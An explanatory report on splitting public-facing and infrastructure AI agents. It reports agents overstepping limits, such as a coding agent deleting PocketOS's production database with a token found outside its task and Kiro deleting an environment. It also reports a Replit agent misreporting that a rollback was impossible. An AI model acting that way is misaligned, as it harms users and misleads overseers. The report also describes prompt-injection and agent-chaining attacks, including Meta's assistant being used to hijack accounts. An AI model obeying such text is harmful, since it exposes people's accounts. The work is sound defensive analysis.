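# Separating public-facing AI agents from infrastructure agents

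## The two kinds of agent and the case for keeping them apart

An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. Companies use these agents in two roles. A public-facing agent takes requests or text from people outside the organisation that runs it, for example to answer customers in a chat window or sort incoming email. An infrastructure agent can change production systems (the live servers and databases that a business depends on), internal records, access rights or credentials. One agent can technically do both jobs, as Meta's support assistant did when it served the public and could change account credentials. The design pattern described here assigns the two roles to separate agents, with different permissions, approval rules and freedom to act alone.

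The main reason for the split is prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it, worded to make the model treat it as an instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model that scores it to approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this weakness may never go away. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no such boundary to enforce. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is manipulated into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The post also passes on a design rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that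 when a model reads a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' email would have only a stranger's privileges, and something else would have to hold the rest.

### One request, followed through

The owner of a small online shop might sign in to the support chat of the company that hosts her website and database. She reports that a faulty plug-in wiped half her orders at noon and asks the company to restore her database from that morning's copy. Restoring it is a privileged action, meaning one that the person requesting it has no right to perform directly. She owns the data, but she has no login on the machines that store the backups.

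The support agent reads her message, the help pages and a list of her databases. It finds two databases, one for the live shop and one for testing, and asks which she means. Then it fills in the hand-off, the message or record that passes a request from one agent to another. Here the hand-off is a form with five fields: account, database, backup, action and ticket number. The account number comes from her signed-in session, even if she typed a different one in the chat, and the form doesn't include the chat itself.

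The form now reaches an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or a program outside the agent permits it. This one is a policy gate, where a program decides by fixed rules, without a person or model. It checks that the account owns the database, that the backup is a copy of that database, and that her contract covers restores. Because a restore overwrites everything written after the backup, the engineer on duty must also approve it at another gate, after seeing the form and the number of orders that would be lost.

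The operations agent acts only after the form is approved. It takes the details from the form, saves a copy of the current database, restores the backup, checks that the shop can open the restored database and writes the result on the ticket. The support agent then tells the customer the result.

| | Can read | Can change | Autonomy level (actions it may take without approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
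| Support agent | The chat, help pages, this customer's list of databases | Tickets and request forms | Reply, label a ticket, submit a form |
| Operations agent | Approved forms, backups, server state | Databases and servers | Inspect backups, save a copy |

Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes a similar arrangement in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to internal data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried to grant the permission itself. In the design he recommends, a separate service holds the power to change access. It takes the details from the approved record, not from the agent, and rechecks the requester's eligibility just before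 acting. This is one team's anecdote and a worked hypothetical, not a measurement, but it shows that an agent can overstep its authority without reading any hostile text.

### The precedent in OpenSSH

Programmers split software along this line long before language models. The practice, called privilege separation, divides a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the powers of the rest. A standard example is OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote servers. Anyone on the internet can connect to a login server, yet the server needs superuser powers (full control of the machine) for tasks such as opening a session under the user's name. In the older design, the process that handled each connection kept those powers throughout, so one exploitable programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

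*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting that process in two. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and the only directory it can access is empty. A small privileged process, the monitor, answers a fixed set of requests from the child, such as signing a key exchange, confirming that a user exists or checking a password. It replies with a signature or a yes or no, so the child never sees the key or the password database. The requests must also follow a set order. For example, the child cannot try a password before the monitor has checked the user name. If a request arrives out of order, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, a new child process runs with only that user's rights.

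They then examined five known flaws in OpenSSH and concluded that the split would have stopped an attacker from gaining superuser powers through any of them. One flaw was in an outside compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. About two thirds of the code now ran without privileges. From this they estimated that two thirds of future errors would give an attacker no extra powers, which they call a back-of-the-envelope figure because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The split required changing roughly 950 of 44,000 lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it caused no noticeable delay at login. OpenSSH's developers later made the separation mandatory.

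In the hosting example, the support agent corresponds to the unprivileged child, and the five-field form serves the same purpose as the monitor's table. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a similar design for agents in general. A planner with low privileges reads untrusted documents and can only propose actions, while a privileged worker executes them and sees only labelled summaries or extracted fields. *Twin Agent* (2026) traces such designs back to Provos and colleagues through Willison's 2023 Dual LLM proposal.

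The analogy is imperfect, though, because OpenSSH's monitor is about 900 lines of ordinary code, while the operations agent is another language model. If the hand-off carried free text, the customer's words would reach a second model that is just as easily confused and can overwrite databases. So the comparison depends on the narrow form at least as much as on having two agents.

### Bernstein's objection

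All of this applies least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. Daniel J. Bernstein, the mathematician who wrote the mail server qmail, thinks the rule is a distraction. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he called it "fundamentally wrong" because taking privileges away may reduce the damage from some flaws but almost never removes the flaws. His example is the part of the old Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses. Researchers had barred it from the local disk, but a bug still let an attacker take it over, falsify the addresses it returned and steal the user's web connections, none of which required the disk. He also criticized qmail's own documentation, which had advertised that an intruder who seized several of its accounts could not take over the system. He pointed out that such an intruder could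 still steal and corrupt all the outgoing mail.

A blog post, *Qmail retrospective* (2025), responds to Bernstein. It accepts that the bug still needs fixing but argues that an attacker who crashes an online shop does less harm than one who steals the customers' names, addresses and card numbers. Bernstein had already conceded that the damage might shrink, so the disagreement is about how much that reduction is worth. It is probably worth more for language models than it was for qmail. Bernstein could tell programmers to write fewer bugs, and by his account that is how qmail stayed secure. If David C is right about prompt injection, there is no equivalent advice for the owner of a support agent.

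But part of Bernstein's argument applies unchanged to agents. He would count code as harmless only if nothing it does can violate the user's security requirements, and the Netscape component failed that test because it handled data from many sources at once. OpenSSH's child process serves a single connection, so an attacker who seizes it before login gains little beyond his own session. If the hosting company's support agent could look up any customer's records, it would fail Bernstein's test even without access to a server, because one malicious message might make it paste other people's details into a reply. Splitting off the operations agent doesn't prevent this, so the company also has to restrict each conversation to the records of the customer taking part.

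### Whose identity the agent carries

In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, November 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, compares an agent that triages support tickets with one that pushes infrastructure changes. Thakker bases the distinction on whether an agent does a job for the business or a task for one person. The triage agent works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it runs under its own identity. It may read the queue but write only routing and labels.

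The infrastructure agent usually does a task for a particular engineer. Each request it makes includes the engineer's identity as well as its own, and the agent can do only what both are permitted to do. The logs show both names. Thakker rules out lending the agent the engineer's login, because nobody could tell the agent's actions from the engineer's, and the agent would have all of the engineer's access.

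His rule for combining identities works better for an engineer than for the shop owner. She has no rights on the company's servers, so she and the operations agent have no permissions in common, and the rule, read strictly, would forbid every restore. In the hosting example, her identity determines which database the request may concern, while the authority to overwrite it comes from the company's rules and the engineer who approves the restore.

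Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The infrastructure agent may open a change and run the plan, a preview of what would happen, but applying the change requires the same review and release process as a human's. The preview alters nothing, so reviewers can still reject a mistaken or hijacked plan before it does any harm. He notes that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy that attaches credentials without showing them to the agent will stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Such a proxy is itself a confused deputy, because it attaches credentials to whatever the agent sends.

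The older name for his rule is separation of duties, which means that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds a warning from an industry analysis that the rule weakens when agents can route approvals through one another. If one agent can persuade another to approve its actions, the second agent is not an independent check.

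### Why an agent is hard to confine

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what the task needs. A phone app has a fixed set of functions, so its developer can request permissions to match, and anyone can check the request against the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed program and no developer in this sense. A user gives it a task in ordinary language at run time.

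In their example, a user asks the agent to post a comment saying the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written a policy that specific before the request arrived. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. Wiping the agent's memory and deriving a new policy would be safe, but it would discard useful work. Keeping the memory means working out new permissions while the model can still read text from strangers.

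In practice, people grant agents too much access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant on GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safe, but the assistant couldn't then do the user's next task, fixing a broken build. Asking permission each time doesn't help much either, since one vendor found that users approved 93% of such prompts. The models' choice of tools adds to the problem. In the simulated tests of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, or switched to one after a temporary failure.

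Rules on individual tool calls help once somebody has written them. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for such rules, which in one benchmark result cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their goal) from 41.2% to 2.2%. Who writes the rules for each new task remains an open problem.

An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the necessary permissions before the agent starts. Noyan (2026) tested this approach in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, training a small classifier on 500 tasks from an invented company and testing it on 100 more. Compared with granting everything, fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4%. But the higher figure includes permissions that the system removed by mistake.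 At the main settings, the classifier withheld a permission the task needed in 21% of cases, above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for real use.

His method has a more awkward problem with public-facing agents, because the classifier trusts the task description, and in a support chat the customer writes it. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if the description is poisoned. Separating the agents means the classifier doesn't have to guess whether a customer's message justifies letting the support agent restore databases, because no customer message does. The operations agent remains as hard to confine as before. The 27.9% figure, which comes from synthetic data, suggests how much excess permission can remain when permissions depend on the role alone.

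### Misuse and error

Suppose a message to the hosting company contains a hidden instruction to restore a rival's database into the sender's account. The support agent may well be fooled and fill out the form. The policy gate rejects the request because the sender's account does not own that database. A single agent with both sets of powers might have restored the database.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points out that an action can be dangerous even when every input is trustworthy. Suppose the shop owner wants her test database restored, and the support agent enters the live one without checking with her. She owns both databases, the backup is genuine, and every field on the form is valid, so the policy gate approves the request. The operations agent never saw the chat, where the word "test" would have revealed the mistake, so only the engineer can stop the restore from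 erasing a day's orders.

Assessing any real case of separated agents therefore requires two sets of evidence, one on whether the split limited what someone could achieve by deliberate misuse and one on whether it limited how far an honest error could spread.

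## Meta's support assistant: a public agent that could change account credentials

In the spring of 2026, Meta's AI support assistant had both roles. It talked to people who were locked out of their accounts and could also start the steps to restore their access. Between mid-April and the end of May, outsiders used it to take over up to 20,225 other people's Instagram accounts, by Meta's count.

### What Meta let the assistant do

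Meta said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an assistant on Facebook to help people recover accounts and change settings. It released the assistant worldwide in March 2026. Meta (2026) listed password resets and profile settings among the tasks the assistant could complete itself, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta's *Customer support* product page also lists changes to contact information.

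Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. The hosting company in the earlier example took the shop owner's account number from her signed-in session. Someone who is locked out has no session, so they must prove that the account they name is theirs.

The usual proof is access to the email address Instagram has on file for the account, since a reset link sent there is useful only to someone who can open that mailbox. In its December post, Meta also mentions recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations. Those signals make it more likely that the real owner is asking, but they don't prove it.

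### How control passed to a stranger

Meta gave its account of the incident in a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). A person who asked the recovery tool for a password reset could supply an email address. The system should have refused the request if that address differed from the one on file. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it did not check this properly and sent the reset link to the supplied address. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone.

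Press accounts differ from Meta's letter on how the password reset worked. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which the assistant linked the new address to the account and then sent that address a one-time password-reset code. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026), the news site TechCrunch verified that an attacker-controlled mailbox had received such a code. In its letter, Meta mentions only a link sent to an unverified address, not a change to the address on file.

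In the press version, the assistant could edit the account record. In Meta's version, it needed only some influence over where a link went. Either power was enough to give someone else control of the account, but anyone drawing up a list of permissions might mistake the second for permission to send an email.

### How many accounts, and whether two-factor authentication held

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The abuse therefore lasted just over six weeks. It may have started earlier, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites reporting that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March.

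Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, two-factor authentication was off, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the true number may be smaller because the real owners may have made some of those logins.

Internal documents described in The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) give a larger figure. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), summarising that report, says that attackers compromised roughly 20,000 of these accounts, and that thousands more had their usernames changed or were temporarily out of their owners' control. Those additional accounts are hard to reconcile with Meta's description of its count as an upper bound.

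The accounts named in the press included those of the cosmetics chain Sephora, the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader and the Obama White House. Meta confirmed the White House account hack but disputed that the hacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attackers. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* says that they bypassed it. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong claims to have lost a secondary account that had it switched on. But Meta says it prevented logins, and the hackers who released the video told their followers that the method failed against every protected account. Meta and the hackers had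 little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is good evidence that the protection worked.

Engadget wrote in a correction on 10 June that attackers had used password resets to target accounts protected by two-factor authentication but had not compromised them. That is probably the best summary of the evidence, though Wong's loss remains unexplained and may have had another cause. Meta's total doesn't show whether any protected accounts were compromised, because it excludes them by definition.

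### What Meta switched off

The Decoder, relying on a blog called The CyberSec Guru, reports that an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May disabled the AI functions with write access to email addresses and password resets. Meta's letter says that the company discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the whole tool that day. It also says that Meta removed the faulty code path from its live systems, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required everyone with a potentially affected account to authenticate again before using it. The letter is better evidence for the dates because it is a formal notice to a regulator from the company that made the fix. In both versions, Meta removed the assistant's ability to change email addresses and reset passwords, and did not rely on making the model harder to fool.

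Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, declared the issue resolved on 1 June. More users reported losing their accounts the next day, The Next Web wrote, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some of them said that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the underlying functions reachable. This is unconfirmed, but a fix can fail this way because hiding a button doesn't revoke the permission behind it.

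The internal documents show that Meta treated the problem as limited to one experiment. According to The New York Times, the company decided to "leave all products on" and pause only IG Forgot Password Chat. In its letter, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

### A confused deputy without prompt injection

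Meta's recovery system had the power to send reset links, and it used that power on behalf of people making these requests, who had no right to redirect the links. This makes the system a confused deputy, as The CyberSec Guru also concluded.

The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection at its core, but Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies as one. He blames Meta for connecting a chatbot to a system that let it "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

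Willison's reading fits Meta's letter better. The attackers openly made the kind of request the tool was built to handle, so they did not need to disguise an instruction as the operator's. A model immune to prompt injection could have passed on the same request. If the letter is accurate, the component that failed was ordinary code. Meta used this to argue that the tool itself "worked properly", but that is a weak defence, because the tool accepted an address from an unidentified person and relied on other code to check it.

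The National Cyber Security Centre's post gives a sensible limit here: a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A logged-out visitor can ask Instagram to send a reset link to the address on file, so an assistant talking to that visitor should be able to do no more than send that link.

Employees might not have done better. The Next Web says that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also trick human support staff into giving unauthorised access. If he is right, neither a model nor an employee should be able to waive the identity check during a conversation.

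### A reworked recovery flow

In a separated version, the public-facing agent could file a recovery request but could not send a code, change an email address or reset a password. It would ask what had gone wrong, explain the options and fill in a form with the account name, the type of problem and a ticket number. The form would have no field for an email address or for the agent to vouch for the person's identity. A back-end recovery service, running ordinary code with fixed rules, would handle the rest of the recovery.

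When someone forgets a password, the service looks up the email address on file and sends a reset link there. This is safe even if a stranger makes the request, because they would still need access to the owner's mailbox to use the link. The agent tells the user that the service has sent a link but never sees the address.

Owners who have also lost access to their email are harder to help, and they are part of the reason for building such an assistant. The CyberSec Guru, quoted by Krebs on Security, lists relinking a lost email address among the common recovery tasks and says that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. A service that accepted only the address on file would permanently lock these owners out.

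For them, the service opens a page outside the chat and requires a different proof, such as approval from a device on which the owner is still signed in. The Decoder suggests a similar confirmation through a verified device. After giving that proof, the person enters the new address on the same page. The service alerts the old address and waits a day or two for an objection before changing the record. Anyone who can't supply the proof goes to a trained employee. Two-factor authentication stays on throughout, so a new password alone doesn't open a protected account.

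### What a second agent would add

This flow would have stopped the attacks described in Meta's letter, mostly because of the ownership check rather than the split between agents. The table varies the number of agents and the ownership check separately. Each cell gives the result when a stranger asks for a reset link to be sent to a new address.

| | No ownership check | Ownership check inside the account system |
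|---|---|---|
| One agent | The stranger gets the link | The system refuses |
| Two agents | The first agent passes on the address, and the second sends the link there | The system refuses |

Without the check, a second agent has no more basis than the first for rejecting the address. More generally, adding agents does not fix missing authentication, a weakness that also exposed the agents of ServiceNow, a business software company, to outsiders who had not logged in. Meta's system may already have been close to the lower left cell, since the letter describes the support tool and the faulty verification code as separate pieces of software.

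The narrow form does help by itself. If it has no address field, a stranger can't use it to redirect the link, even if a programmer has forgotten the comparison. But Meta could have applied least privilege to its single assistant by giving it an equally narrow function, one that takes an account name and sends a link to the address on file.

The location of the check matters more than the number of agents. Meta's plan to repair the check in "the Instagram recovery entry point" suggests that each route into account recovery may have had its own. If so, developers could omit the check each time they add a button or chatbot. If the check is made where the password is changed, every route has to pass it, much as every privileged request in OpenSSH has to pass the monitor.

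A check there also catches honest mistakes. Under the faulty system, an owner who mistyped her email address while asking for a reset could have given control of her account to whoever owned the mistyped address. The comparison would reject her request as it would a thief's. The bug was presumably an honest mistake too, and strangers were able to exploit it thousands of times because the public had been given a tool that reached the faulty code.

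Taking powers away from the public-facing agent is still worthwhile as a safeguard against missed checks. According to Meta's product page, the assistant also helps with privacy controls and contact information, and the company could overlook a check on any of these. An agent that can only file requests can't directly use the unprotected function. The component receiving the requests needn't be an agent, though. For password resets, an ordinary program is better because it applies the same rule however persuasive the request is.

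A second agent is useful when no fixed rule can decide a case. Suppose two people claim the same account and both send documents. An agent that never sees the chat could compare the documents with the account's history and recommend a decision. It would still be reading documents from the claimants, one of whom may be lying, so it should not be able to change the address itself. An employee would make the final decision, and the agent might shorten the wait for people like the victims in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, who said they had no way to reach a human about their problem.

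## PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro: coding agents with access to production

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Four months earlier, according to the Financial Times, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had taken down a service for Amazon's cloud customers in much the same way. Unlike Meta's assistant, which did harm because strangers asked it to, both agents were working for engineers, and no report of either case mentions an attacker.

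### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS rented its servers from the hosting company Railway. Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool whose agent writes and runs code, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

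To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may use a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent it to Railway in a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to be the production one. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. Crane said this took nine seconds. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy he could still reach was three months old.

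When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible but weak evidence. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane went through his files on screen, warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what the agent did. (ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has its own reasons to take an interest.)

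The agent also admitted to breaking its rules. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. Read literally, this doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. ServiceNow describes a broader ban on destructive commands in the same rules file, but that was also only text for the model to read. The coding platform Replit had a similar failure in July 2025. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that its agent deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes, then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

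### The date and the witnesses

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted on 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Reports with the later date have probably confused the date of Crane's post with the date of the deletion.

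Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The evidence for the earlier steps, including the credential mismatch and the agent's reasons, comes from Crane's statements and the files he showed ServiceNow. Neither source is neutral. Railway has a reputation to protect, and Crane had contacted lawyers and, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports, blamed Railway's design more than the agent.

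### A token that could do too much

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab disputes this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

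Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had been limited to staging. But a staging-only token might not have worked for the job Crane had in mind, because a company's public web domains presumably belong to its production system. That job needed a token that could change domains but not volumes. As Abdelwahab describes them, none of the three kinds of token can be limited this way. He mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, the system through which users authorise outside apps.

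Giving the agent its own identity wouldn't have been enough either. Even if Crane had issued it a separate login limited to staging, the agent could still have found the domain token in the other file, and Railway would have accepted it. PocketOS would also have needed to keep that token out of the agent's reach, or use a setup like Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which can use credentials without ever holding them.

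Railway now recommends connecting agents through a server that issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still pick the wrong tool or project. Railway also still lets agents sign in as the user. In the sample session on its page for coding agents, a one-command installation ends with the agent reporting that it is signed in "as you".

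### A deletion with no second step

Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, where the deletion took effect immediately. A Railway representative explained in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that the grace period already existed but that this API call bypassed it.

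Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete for itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement, since an agent can type the name too. His other suggestions, such as approval by text message or email, would work as long as the agent couldn't read the messages.

Railway chose a delay and extended the 48-hour window to the API. The agent can still make the volume disappear without permission, but the safeguard works if someone notices in time, even if nobody judged the request correctly beforehand. Crane had noticed and alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes.

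### The lost weekend and the recovery

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

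OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, calls this a 30-hour outage. But Crane's figure referred to Railway's response: 30 hours after the deletion, it still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. He doesn't say how long the service was completely down.

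The data came back on Sunday. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored it within 30 minutes of his contacting Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all its customers, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website. So a usable copy seems to have existed all weekend, while Crane was rebuilding bookings by hand. Railway has since begun delaying the deletion of backups as well.

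### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

Four unnamed Amazon employees told the Financial Times for a February 2026 report that in mid-December engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. In their account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided it was best to delete the environment, the set of resources the system ran in, and rebuild it. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave them the same permissions. The change did not require a second person's approval, as it normally would have.

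Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The company added, in comments quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

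These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. An engineer could have had too much access, and Kiro could have inherited it and used it to delete the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. A person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with the same access. But the access doesn't explain why deletion was chosen as the repair, and only the newspaper has given an account of that.

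Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this doesn't separate duties if the request goes to the engineer running the agent, because the person who wants the change also approves it. Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer had turned the request off.

Employees also told the Financial Times of a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company said elsewhere that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", a narrower denial that does not rule out an internal failure.

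Afterwards Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Whatever part Kiro played, peer review addresses the missing approval that the newspaper described, but it doesn't give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer. Thakker's rule against lending an agent an engineer's login would do that if the agent's own permissions were narrower.

### Which controls would have stopped the deletions

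The table assumes that the Financial Times account of Kiro is correct.

| Control | PocketOS | Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | No, because the agent could still use the token it found | Yes, if that identity had no right to delete environments |
| A token limited to staging | Yes, if the agent could find no broader one | Yes, but it would also have blocked the changes the engineers wanted |
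| A policy gate on deletion | Yes, if Railway ran it inside the API | Yes, if Kiro could not bypass it |
| A second approver | Yes, if the approver saw that the volume was live | Probably, if the approver saw that the plan included deletion |
| Backups stored apart | No, but PocketOS could have restored recent data itself | No, and no report mentions lost data |

The policy gate looks the most useful of these, since deleting a production database is rare and a program can recognise it without understanding the agent's reasons. The gate might, for example, block any agent from deleting a volume attached to a live service. It has to run where the deletion happens. Crane notes that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one.

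A second approver can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only if they read the request. Users who approve nearly every prompt, like those Parkinson and colleagues mention, would have been a poor safeguard here.

Crane stressed that he had paid for the best model on the market, but a newer model doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In July 2026 Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame'") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production environment for a test environment. This time only part of the data was recovered from backups.

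### Why distance from the public did not help

Keeping an infrastructure agent away from the public removes one source of bad instructions, but neither of these agents needed bad instructions to do damage. The PocketOS agent started with a legitimate task, met an obstacle and chose a destructive way around it, and Kiro apparently did something similar. Even if PocketOS had run a separate support agent for its car rental customers, with no access to Railway, the coding agent would still have found the token.

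The same could happen in the hosting company described earlier, where the policy gate and the engineer check the form before the operations agent sees it. Suppose the form is a correct request to restore the test database, but the restore fails because of a bad credential. An agent with full control of the servers might then delete the wrong volume while trying to fix the error. Neither check would catch this, because both take place before the agent starts work. The company also needs to configure the servers themselves to give the agent access only to the database named on the form.

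An agent without access to production can still cause an error there if an engineer acts on its advice. Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site in an internal note, but denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In a later correction, it said that its systems had allowed the engineering team's error to have "broader impact than it should have". Removing the agent's permissions would not have prevented the error, because the engineer had separate permissions.

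## ServiceNow: separate agents that could call on one another

Large companies use ServiceNow's software to run their IT help desks, where employees file tickets and support staff deal with them. Now Assist, ServiceNow's generative AI platform, adds AI agents to this work. Each agent has its own tools, so one might only read tickets while another edits records. In 2025, however, agents on the same team could call on each other by default. That November, Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, described using this default to get a ticket-reading agent to call on one that could change records.

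### How the agents found each other

ServiceNow's *Explore AI agents* gives the example of a password reset shared among four agents. One interprets the request, another verifies the account details, a third runs a security check, and a fourth resets the password. This divides the work by skill, but the first agent's power still depends on what it can get the fourth to do.

The Orchestrator connects the agents. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* describes it as a central management system that agents use when they have problems. According to AppOmni, a second component, the ReAct Engine, assigns tasks, and when it needs an agent, the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable one among the discoverable agents on the team for that chat channel.

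Three default settings put most agents within its reach. Both language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other. Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. An administrator who published a ticket-reading agent and a record-editing agent to the same channel therefore linked them, often without realising it.

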